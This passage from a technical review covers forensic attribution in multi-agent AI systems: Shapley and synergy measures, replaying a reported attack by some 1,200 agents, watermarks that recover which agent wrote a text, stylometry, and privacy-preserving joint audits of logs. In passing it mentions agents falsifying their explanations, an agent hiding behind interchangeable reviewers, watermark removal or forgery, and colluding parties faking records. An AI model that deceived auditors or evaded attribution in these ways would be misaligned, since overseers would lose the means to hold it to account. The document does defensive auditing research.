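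This test can catch B when C was only a backup. But it takes one event or agent at a time, so when B and C both approved, it would find A's attachment and neither approval. Sardianos and colleagues address such cases with a separate measure, the synergy residual. Let $v(S)$ now be the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator removes all the agents in $S$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{v(N) - \sum_{i \in N} v(\{i\})}{v(N)}$$

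A value near 1 means that removing everyone would have prevented the harm but removing any one agent would not.

| Condition for harm | Effect of removing one agent | Shapley shares | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B and C act | B: 1, C: 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Either B or C acts | B: 0, C: 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| A acts, and either B or C acts | A: 1, B: 0, C: 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0 |

The residual distinguishes the top two cases, which have identical Shapley shares. In the email example, however, A's large effect cancels out the redundancy between B and C, so $\rho$ is 0. An agent that wanted to hide behind interchangeable reviewers could keep the residual low by including one indispensable participant. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in mixed cases like this. It would help to hold A's attachment in place and report the residual separately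 for each group of agents with the same function, such as the reviewers.

HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues, reports cause, responsibility and accountability separately. It uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents. It then follows the delegation chain to people and firms, weighing what each could have foreseen and whether each could have intervened, but it gives no formula for the weights.

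The requirement for E3 protects people from confident accusations based on one party's log. It also gives firms a reason to avoid outside witnesses, because a firm that never arranges for them could not be named in a finding. A regulator could remove this incentive by penalising firms that fail to arrange for outside witnesses.

### An attack involving 1,200 agents

METR's August 2026 report on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face covers about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators may be able to tell from such records which agents discussed a plan or passed on a file, but it is much harder to tell which agents the attack depended on. Removing one agent at a time and replaying the attack 20 times for each would take 24,000 replays. Checking for agents that could have replaced each other would mean testing about 719,000 pairs. Each replay would also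 need a copy of the target's systems as they were in July.

The agents' own statements are also weak evidence of their roles, given the falsification attempts mentioned earlier. HANSARD's sensible rule is to record an agent's explanation as something the agent wrote but never to use it as evidence of cause.

With this many agents, an auditor would probably have to test the effect of removing groups of them. Removing every agent that did one kind of work might stop an attack even if removing any one of them would not. That result would show that the attack depended on that kind of work, which may be enough to decide what to change, but it would not single out any agent in the group.

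### Labels for joint causes, and how sure an auditor must be

Researchers can't use either kind of benchmark label to test whether a method finds joint causes. Experts have to judge what would have happened in runs that never took place, and each planted label comes from a single error. Researchers could instead plant several mistakes in an environment they can restore exactly, making some redundant and others harmful only in combination, and then run every combination of removals. Four suspect actions have 16 combinations, so replaying each one 50 times would take 800 runs. To pass, a method would have to return every set of actions whose removal prevents the harm, with no unnecessary actions in any set. In the email example, those sets are A's attachment alone and both approvals together.

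An auditor also needs to know how likely a particular finding is to be right. DeFA's best step accuracy on Who&When is 52.7%, but some of its answers are surely more reliable than others, and Deng and colleagues don't report confidence for individual cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose first validating any method that estimates causes without replay on cases that replay has verified, and reporting how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Until then, answers that are right about half the time can help an auditor decide where to look for a fault, but they aren't reliable enough to justify ending a supplier's contract.

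Even with replay, the auditor must decide how large an effect has to be to count as a cause. In the example with 20 replays of each version, the interval for B's approval started at about 0.20, so the approval would count as a cause with a threshold of 0.1 but not with one of 0.3. Sardianos and colleagues require the investigator to declare the threshold but don't suggest a value. The firm and its auditor should therefore set one before an incident, when neither knows whom it would implicate.

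## Recovery: attributing actions when the logs are gone

Replay and failure attribution both start from a log that shows which agent did what, but sometimes an auditor has only the finished text. Suppose agent A summarises a customer's history, agent B drafts a reply, and an employee pastes both into a support ticket. The ticketing system stores the text, the time and the employee's name, but not which agent wrote which part, the tool calls or the approvals. If the firm later deletes the harness's log, or a supplier holds it and won't share it, the ticket may be the only evidence left. Nian and colleagues consider this normal in deployments with several parties, because people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and other systems.

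### A signal in the choice of words

Implicit execution tracing (IET) puts the author's identity into the text itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, use the fact that a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several reasonable choices. Each agent has a secret key that makes some choices slightly more likely:

1. The software uses the agent's key and the preceding token to shuffle the vocabulary into a new order.
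2. The key also determines a fixed pattern of high and low values over the positions in that order.
3. The software slightly raises the probability of tokens at positions with high values, and the model then picks a token as usual.

The auditor has a registry of all the keys and can repeat the shuffle for every agent. For the token $y_j$ at position $j$, agent $a$'s score $x_j(a)$ is the value that $a$'s pattern gives to the token's shuffled position. One token shows very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a sliding window of $w$ tokens:

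$$x_j(a) = k_p(a)\big[\mathcal{P}(k_\pi^{(j)}, y_j)\big], \qquad f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

Here $k_p(a)$ is the pattern and $\mathcal{P}(k_\pi^{(j)}, y_j)$ is the token's position after the shuffle. The agent that wrote the window should have a clearly positive average, while the others should average about zero. To find where one agent's text gives way to another's, the auditor computes the leader's margin $z_t$ over the runner-up and adds up its deviations from the mean margin $\bar z$:

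$$z_t = f(t,\hat a_t) - \max_{a' \neq \hat a_t} f(t,a'), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i \leq t} (z_i - \bar z)$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the leading agent. A boundary lies where $C_t$ is furthest from zero, provided that it exceeds a set threshold. The auditor repeats this within each part, labels each segment with its leading agent, and reads off the order.

Take an invented text of eight tokens, the first four by agent A and the last four by agent B. A's key gives them scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. B's key gives −0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. With windows of four tokens, the mean margin is 0.285:

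| Tokens in window | A's average | B's average | Margin $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.400 | −0.050 | 0.450 | 0.165 |
| 2–5 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 3–6 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.025 | −0.255 |
| 4–7 | −0.025 | 0.300 | 0.325 | −0.215 |
| 5–8 | −0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |

The sum is furthest from zero for tokens 3 to 6, the window centred on the true boundary. Applied literally, the formula starts B's segment at token 3, so it wrongly assigns two of A's tokens to B.

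Nian and colleagues use windows of 64 tokens, which worked best in their tests on chains of four agents. Token accuracy was 0.86 with 64 tokens, about 0.81 with 16, and 0.77 and 0.64 in two runs with 256. A single sentence that an agent contributed to an email could easily be shorter than a 64-token window.

### Who wrote it, and who got it wrong

The main experiment used four to six agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, one central agent deals with all the others, and in a tree the work passes along branches. Each of the nine settings had 484 samples, and every agent ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives ranges over the nine settings:

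| Method | Token accuracy | Segment overlap | Similarity of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IET | 0.818–0.867 | 0.814–0.843 | 0.912–0.949 |
| Two earlier text watermarks, one key per agent | 0.744–0.842 | 0.612–0.730 | 0.332–0.617 |
| Comparison with typical text from each agent, no signal | 0.729–0.766 | 0.579–0.637 | 0.777–0.834 |
| Two language models reading the text | 0.192–0.321 | 0.110–0.191 | not measured |

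Token accuracy is the share of tokens that the method assigns to the right agent. Segment overlap is the number of tokens that an agent wrote and the method also assigned to it, divided by the number that the agent wrote or was assigned, averaged over agents. The last column compares which agent's text follows which.

IET's token accuracy was only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the better earlier watermark's in each setting, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key. IET improved the recovered order much more. The method without any signal came within 5 to 12 points of IET's token accuracy, which suggests that the agents' roles or topics made their texts fairly easy to tell apart.

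The much lower figure of 21.5% to 24.5% measures whether a program can name the agent that made a run fail. For this test, Nian and colleagues took failed runs from Who&When, the benchmark described earlier, and replaced every agent's name with the same generic label. IET then restored the names, and Llama 3.1 8B looked for the agent at fault:

| How the model read the log | Names present | Names removed, no signal | Names restored by IET |
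|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

Even with every name present, the model identified the agent at fault in only 33% to 54% of runs. IET's result includes both these diagnostic errors and its own errors in restoring names. The 0% to 4.2% accuracy on logs without names is a weak baseline, because a model can hardly name an agent when the log contains no names. An auditor who knew that four agents took part would guess correctly 25% of the time.

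Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that such methods are better at identifying which agent fails most often across many logs than at diagnosing a single failure. The methods could help a firm decide which agent to improve, but they could not settle a dispute about one email.

### What the text cannot give back

IET could show that agent B wrote the sentence disclosing a customer's illness, but not which records B had queried, who approved the email or whether agent A had told B to include the illness. The order of segments also doesn't reveal which agents messaged each other, since an agent may have shaped the answer without writing any of the final text. A rule that depends on an approval stays undecidable, as it would with any other missing field.

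The experiments also used agents' outputs joined end to end. In practice, a final agent often rewrites everyone's drafts into one email, so every token would carry that agent's signal. The auditor could identify the agent that edited the email but couldn't tell which agent supplied the disclosure.

A key identifies an agent, not the person using it. Similarly, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that ordinary watermarks can show at best which model wrote a text, not which account ran it. If 200 employees share agent B, a perfect result from IET would still leave 200 possible users.

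Finally, the signal has to be in place before the incident. IET changes the model's token probabilities, so a firm that uses a hosted model would probably need the provider's cooperation. The loss in quality seems small. Nian and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, but with only 100 problems of each type they could have missed a modest change.

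### Short and predictable text

A signal in word choice needs words to choose between. If an agent always writes "Your order has been dispatched", its key has nothing to influence. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, calculated the lowest possible miss rate for a watermark that leaves the probability of every text unchanged. If $P(x)$ is the probability of text $x$ and $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of false alarms on unmarked text, the miss rate is at least

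$$\sum_{x:\,P(x)>\alpha} \big(P(x)-\alpha\big)$$

IET changes these probabilities. If there are at least $1/\alpha$ possible texts, a change of $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance lowers the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$.

An auditor of several agents also has to tell them apart. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, proved that with $T$ possible identities, the best achievable miss rate is exactly

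$$\beta^* = 1 - \sum_x \min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{T},\, P(x)\right)$$

Naming the wrong agent counts as a miss here. Suppose 90% of an agent's replies are the standard sentence about dispatch, the other 10% are spread evenly over 100 different wordings, and $\alpha$ is 1%. Even an ideal watermark would miss 89% of replies with one possible agent, 89.75% with four and about 95% with 20.

Longer text helps, but the length needed rises quickly as the text becomes more predictable. Huang, Zhu and colleagues show that this length grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{h}\log\frac{1}{h}$, where $h$ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how much choice the model has. If $h$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the auditor needs about 20 times as many tokens. This result assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of real text.

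These bounds apply to unedited text by a single author, whereas the ticket has two authors and an unknown boundary between their text. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) gives error bounds for finding several watermarked segments in one text, but only for separating marked from unmarked text. Nobody appears to have derived a bound for assigning each segment to one of several agents, which is what IET tries to do.

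### Removal and false accusation

Nian and colleagues tested how ordinary changes to the text affect token accuracy when the true segment boundaries are supplied. Cutting off up to a quarter of the text lowered accuracy by less than 1%, moderate rewriting lowered it by 2.4% to 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. They assume honest agents and leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope.

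In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark can be strong enough that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly damaging the quality of the output. They expect those assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. An auditor who finds no watermark therefore can't conclude that no agent wrote the text.

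False accusation may be the more serious problem for an audit. IET assigns each segment to the registered agent with the highest score, and its published procedure has no "none of them" option. If the employee typed the disputed sentence, IET would still attribute it to an agent. Nian and colleagues found that adding eight unused keys to a registry of four barely changed token accuracy (0.863 to 0.860), but this shows only that the extra keys rarely outscore the true author's key.

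A minimum score would let the auditor answer "none of them", but it would have to rise as the registry grew. If each of 1,000 keys had an independent 0.1% chance of matching an unmarked passage, the chance of at least one false match would be 63%.

Someone could also frame an agent. *TrajMark* (2026), a watermark for the actions of coding agents, uses one secret key to create and check marks, so anyone who holds the key can produce a valid mark for any label. IET's registry creates the same risk because the auditor holds the same keys the agents write with. Digital signatures avoid this risk because auditors check them with a public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

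### Marks in actions instead of words

Several newer methods put the signal in an agent's actions. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that logs of tool calls usually don't keep the original tokens, so most of a text watermark is lost. TRACE instead uses a secret key to influence which action the agent picks, without changing the overall probability of each action. Gao and colleagues prove that each decision contributes a signal of at least half its entropy, and that a forced choice contributes nothing.

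Most tasks give an agent few real choices. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 usable groups of decisions per task on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and 23 to 25 decision steps on ALFWorld, a simulated household. An auditor would have to pool many short tasks to identify the agent. The methods also need a surviving log of actions, so they help when the agents' names are missing from the log but not when only a pasted email remains. According to *Is This Your Agent?* (2026), it is still an open question how reliably these methods work as an agent's circumstances change.

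### Attribution by writing style

Attributing text by its style needs no preparation, so it's the only option here for text that nobody marked. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked five language models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. The three strongest named the right company for about 98% or more of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight companies, the best result was 35%, and no model named the exact source more than 10.7% of the time. The same three attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, so an auditor who relied on them could blame the wrong supplier.

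A classifier trained on the relevant models can do better. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) trained one to recognise four model families in political analyses from which he had removed the models' names. It scored 0.978 out of 1 (F1) on new statements. It also had an "unknown" category, but its training data included examples of that category, so the result doesn't show how it would treat an unfamiliar model. For code, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports accuracy above 97% in distinguishing models as similar as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

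None of these tests distinguishes between two agents that run on the same model, which is the case IET was built for. Style may be more useful for checking whether a person wrote the disputed sentence. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts as AI prose. But those texts averaged several hundred words, so the rate may not hold for one sentence in a ticket.

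Naming the person is harder unless they have published a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 private conference reviews, but Claude Opus 5.5 identified no one when given 91 stories by writers unknown to it. Ordinary polishing by a language model also removes much of a person's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared style and could match only 14.3% of texts rewritten by GPT-5.4 to their originals.

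### Tests that are still missing

Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the IET experiments. Adversarial recovery also remains an open problem, including Nian and colleagues' question about the information-theoretic limits of recovery without logs.

A useful replication would include passages by people and by unregistered agents, and allow the method to return "none of them". Researchers would fix the minimum score in advance and report false accusations separately for each segment length and registry size. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unmarked passage in 1,000 leads to an accusation, they would need about 3,000 such passages with no false matches. They should also test emails that a final agent has rewritten, and have an independent team try to remove or forge the signal within agreed limits on changes to the text.

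## Recovery: reaching one verdict from records held by several parties

When an agent works across several companies, the logs may exist, but no auditor has all of them. Suppose the firm in the email case rents its agent from a vendor and sends its mail through an outside provider. The firm has the approval records, the vendor has the log of the agent's steps, and the provider has the delivery records. In their sixth open problem, Nian and colleagues ask how such parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

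None of the three can simply hand over its log, because the firm's approvals name customers, the vendor's steps reveal how its product works, and the provider's log includes other clients' mail. Each could also gain by withholding something. The firm might want to hide that an employee approved the disclosure. The vendor might want to hide that its agent changed the recipient after approval, and the provider might want to hide that it delivered an email twice.

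### Matching approvals to deliveries

Suppose the firm claims that every email the provider delivered for it in March had prior approval. A joint check has five steps:

1. The parties agree on the rule, including which deliveries count, what an approval must cover, whether it also covers retries, and how far apart their clocks may be.
2. They match each delivery with an approval, using a shared identifier or the recipient and the attachment's hash.
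3. They work out whether the approval came first.
4. They test each match for other conditions, such as whether the approver had the necessary authority.
5. They report every delivery without an approval and every approval without a delivery.

Take five cases, with clocks that may differ by up to five seconds:

| Approval (firm's clock) | Delivery (provider's clock) | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:10 | 10:00:40 | Approval came first |
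| 11:15:00 | 11:15:04 | Undecidable |
| 12:30:20 | 12:30:00 | Violation, unless an earlier approval is missing |
| None | 14:05:00 | Violation, unless an approval is missing |
| 15:00:00 | None | No violation, but a delivery may be missing |

In the last case, the employee may have approved an email that the agent never sent, or the provider may have left a delivery out of its log. The vendor's log could show whether the agent called the mail service after 15:00, so it is relevant even though the rule mentions only approvals and deliveries.

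### Establishing order when clocks disagree

Let $a$ be the approval time on the firm's clock, $d$ the delivery time on the provider's clock, and $\delta$ the largest possible difference between the clocks. The true time from approval to delivery lies between $d-a-\delta$ and $d-a+\delta$. For the email at 11:15, this range is −1 to 9 seconds, so the provider may have delivered the email up to a second before the employee approved it. An auditor can conclude that the approval came first only if $d-a > \delta$, and that the delivery came first only if $d-a < -\delta$.

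The parties should fix $\delta$ before any dispute. Once a dispute begins, a firm whose log shows a late approval would benefit from claiming that its clock was unreliable, because a larger $\delta$ makes more cases undecidable. A party can also record a false time. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) treats the creation time on a signed snapshot of a log as the signer's own claim, not as independent evidence.

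The parties can avoid relying on clocks by making the email's delivery depend on the approval. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a completed action produces a signed receipt, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt. If the provider delivers the email only after receiving the approval receipt, and logs the receipt's hash, the auditor can establish that the approval came first without comparing clocks. The auditor still has to trust that the provider applied the check.

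Anchoring is less useful for establishing the order of events, because an anchor shows only that a record existed by a given time. If the firm anchors its approvals every hour, the anchor cannot show that an approval at 11:15:00 preceded a delivery four seconds later. The order of entries on a blockchain may also reflect fees and batching rather than the order in which events happened. Brömme therefore proposes a controller that numbers events and links them by hash. Three companies would have to share one controller or link three of their own.

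Entries can also reach the auditor late, so a delivery may look unapproved until the firm's log arrives. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a way to check timed rules when messages to the monitor are late or lost.

### Comparing logs without sharing them

Before any dispute, each party can anchor its log by depositing fingerprints of it with the other two. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the parties need a separate agreement on access to the log entries, since depositing a fingerprint doesn't oblige a party to produce the entries themselves.

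For a dispute over a single email, disclosing only the relevant entries is probably enough. Alshammari and Bahsi package the evidence about one message in a bundle that a reviewer can check offline. Depending on the policy, the bundle includes the sender's signature, proof that the message is in the log, a witness's signature on the log's state, evidence of delegated authority and a receipt signed by the receiver. Their verifier does not treat a log entry as proof that the message arrived. They tested it on 1,200 valid bundles from 300 synthetic healthcare workflows, and in a separate test it rejected all 17 faulty cases. The tests did not involve an independent witness, because one team administered both the log's key and the witness's key. The method also can't reveal a delivery for which nobody kept a bundle.

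To check all of March, the parties have to compare whole logs. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists share without showing each other the rest. In a common version, the firm and the provider convert each email's identifier $x$ into an element $H(x)$ of a mathematical group. The firm raises its elements to a secret power $f$, and the provider raises its own to a secret power $p$. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's elements to its own secret power. Because

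$$\big(H(x)^f\big)^p = \big(H(x)^p\big)^f$$

a shared identifier produces the same result on both sides. The provider can then see which of its deliveries have no matching approval. The secret powers are necessary because anyone who received plain hashes could test guesses against them. However, the method needs identical identifiers, does not compare times, and cannot stop a party from leaving items off its list.

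Secure multiparty computation can also handle times and totals. It often starts by splitting each value into random shares. For example, a party could split 200 into 90, 250 and 116, which add up to 200 after subtracting 256, and send each share to a different computer. Any two shares reveal nothing about the original number. To add hidden numbers, each computer adds the shares it holds. To multiply or compare them, the computers must exchange further messages.

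*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Inter-Organizational Process Mining* (2019) applies this approach to event logs split among several companies. Its basic query counts how often one type of event directly follows another. From these counts, an auditor could learn that deliveries usually follow approvals, but not which delivery lacked an approval.

*Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that checks rules as events occur. It divides the monitor among three computers, which update its hidden state at each step and reveal only whether the latest event broke the rule. One of the paper's tests resembles the approval rule, since it checks that nobody locks or unlocks the same lock twice in a row. The protocol stops at the first violation, so an audit that needs a full list of violations would have to change it. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*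 (2025) describes a protocol that also hides the rule from the monitored system, but a joint audit has little use for this because the parties must agree on the rule.

Another option is the zero-knowledge proof, which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested for showing that an event followed a rule without revealing its content. In a case study by Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, a trading agent proves that an order is within a $10 million cap without disclosing its size. The agent publishes a commitment

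$$C_v = vG + rH$$

where $v$ is the size of the order, $r$ is a random number, and $G$ and $H$ are public. The commitment fixes $v$ but hides it. Anyone can compute $\text{cap}\cdot G - C_v$, which is a commitment to the difference between the cap and the order, and the agent proves that this difference is not negative. The same construction could probably test order. If $v$ is the approval time in whole seconds and the cap is $d-\delta-1$, the firm could prove that the approval came first without revealing exactly when.

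*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a system for proving facts about a session of messages between agents, such as how many messages of each type it contained. The system can show that messages had the right format, but not that an approval covered a particular delivery.

| Method | What others learn | Measured cost | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Matching identifiers and the length of each list | No measurement in this work | None |
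| Process mining on shared data | Query result, number of cases, number of event types and length of the longest case | Described as usable in practice | Real business logs |
| Monitor split over three computers | Whether each step broke the rule | 0.06–1.3 seconds per step | Doors, locks, vehicle positions and blood sugar |
| Proof about one number | Whether the number is within the limit | 6.2 ms to create, 1.0 ms to check | A constructed trading order |
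| Proof about a message session | Number of messages of each type and a hash of each message | Reported as below 4.14% overhead | Short messages between agents |

For 100,000 steps, the split monitor would take between just under two hours and about 35 hours. An earlier method, which Karimi and colleagues report takes at least 18 seconds per step, would take more than 20 days. The split monitor's speed depends on the assumption that every computer follows the protocol and no two pool their information. If the firm, the vendor and the provider each ran one computer, any two of them could combine their shares and read the third's records.

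Proofs about single numbers are fast enough for a long log. Gopalakrishna's times appear to be for one range check, while the cap needs two, so proving the order of 100,000 approvals and deliveries would take about 10 to 20 minutes on one processor. However, the firm could commit to a false approval time. Gopalakrishna proposes using protected hardware to certify the software that read the value, but has tested this only with a mock authority. Observers could also see who requested which proof and when.

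The message proofs are much further from practical use. Jing and Qi limited each message to 64 bytes, shorter than most emails. They tested up to 512 messages per proof and settled on eight, because proving time grew faster than the number of messages. The 4.14% figure is hard to interpret because they describe it once as the overhead of creating proofs and once as the share of time spent on verification.

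### Existence, truth and completeness

Brömme's black-box architecture aims to preserve evidence outside the agents' reach. Each event record lists the actor, the recipient, the policy, hashes of the message and its context, and references to any approval or tool call. The system converts the event to a fixed format, hashes it, anchors the hash and issues a certificate that links the hash to details such as the event's type and time. The content stays in the company's storage. The company anchors important events, such as approvals and data transfers, immediately and routine messages in batches.

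In Brömme's example, a company's agents find a suspicious cloud setting and correct it after an analyst approves. The recorder anchors the finding, the handover between agents, the recommendation, the approval, the parameters of the tool call and the resulting state. The example is hypothetical and involves only one company. Brömme reports no evaluation of performance or security.

In the March case, an anchor would show that an approval existed and had not changed since it was anchored, and the employee's signature would show whose key signed it. Together they would not show that the employee saw the real attachment or that the firm also anchored its refusals.

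The other parties' logs can help test whether a record is complete. Brömme's monitoring component could also check whether the record contains all expected events, provided an independent source defines which events to expect. In a joint audit, the provider's deliveries could show which approvals to expect, and the vendor's tool calls could show which deliveries to expect.

### Missing and conflicting records

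With three logs, an auditor has to consider every history that fits all of them. If the firm provides no approval records for a given hour, the auditor cannot decide whether any delivery in that hour followed the rule, as in the earlier case of the lost approval log. The vendor's log can fill the gap only if it contains trustworthy copies of the approvals, such as copies that carry the employee's signature.

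One party's record can be enough to show a violation, as when the provider's log lists a delivery to a banned address. Showing a violation of the approval rule also requires evidence that nobody approved the email. An admission by the firm would be strong evidence of this because it harms the firm.

Conflicting logs need a separate verdict. Suppose the provider's log shows that the vendor's agent submitted an email at 14:05, but the vendor's supposedly complete log contains no such call. If the auditor assumes that both logs are accurate and complete, no possible history is consistent with both. The definition given earlier returns a verdict of compliance if every possible history complies and a verdict of violation if every one violates. When there are no possible histories, both conditions are trivially true, so the definition would return both verdicts.

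When logs disagree, the auditor should report the conflict, then work out the verdict again assuming that each log in turn is wrong. If the verdict is the same every time, no single false log could have changed it. Otherwise, the auditor needs another record, such as the recipient's copy of an email. Taking a majority vote would be risky, since two logs may agree only because one party copied its entry from the other.

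The parties can agree in advance whose claim fails when the records are inconclusive, without changing the auditor's finding. A contract could state that a party cannot benefit from the absence of a record it had to keep. If the firm lost its approval records, the auditor would still report "undecidable", but the firm would fail to prove its claim about March. If the vendor withheld the record of the agent's steps, it could not use that record's absence to deny that its agent had changed the recipient. The contract would need an exception for cases where another party caused the loss.

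Alshammari and Bahsi's verifier also resolves doubt against the party that needs the evidence, since it accepts a bundle only if every required check succeeds. A rejected bundle does not prove that the underlying claim is false.

### Identifiers, long logs, collusion and borders

Matching records remains difficult when companies use different log formats. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), two organisations exchange only the public keys of the authorities that certify their agents. Each keeps its own rules and log, and the requesting agent signs its request. If both sides logged the signed request, an auditor could match the entries exactly. But the employee may approve a document before the agent writes the request, and mail servers add headers and may re-encode attachments. The approved document, the request and the delivered email can therefore all have different hashes. An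 approval identifier included in the email would link them, as long as every system that handles the email preserves it.

None of the work discussed here measures the whole joint check on agent logs. Besides matching events and comparing times, the parties would have to prove that their inputs match the fingerprints they deposited earlier. This means computing many hashes inside the proof or the shared computation, which is much slower than computing them normally.

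Collusion limits all these methods. If the firm and the vendor both delete their records of an email, an auditor can still find it in the provider's log. But if all three agree on a false history before they exchange fingerprints, their records will pass every later check, and an auditor could contradict them only with an outside record, such as the recipient's.

A joint audit may also take longer than legal deadlines allow. Brömme notes that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires certain organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to authorities, so the duty to report does not by itself entitle the firm to see the vendor's log.

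If the vendor is in another country, the firm's regulator may be unable to compel the vendor to disclose anything, and data protection law may restrict what the vendor can send abroad. Gopalakrishna leaves the legal arrangements between organisations out of scope. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much data has to cross the border. A 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets names them as a way to verify a statement about a person without revealing the underlying data. It is unclear whether an authority entitled to the records would accept a proof instead.
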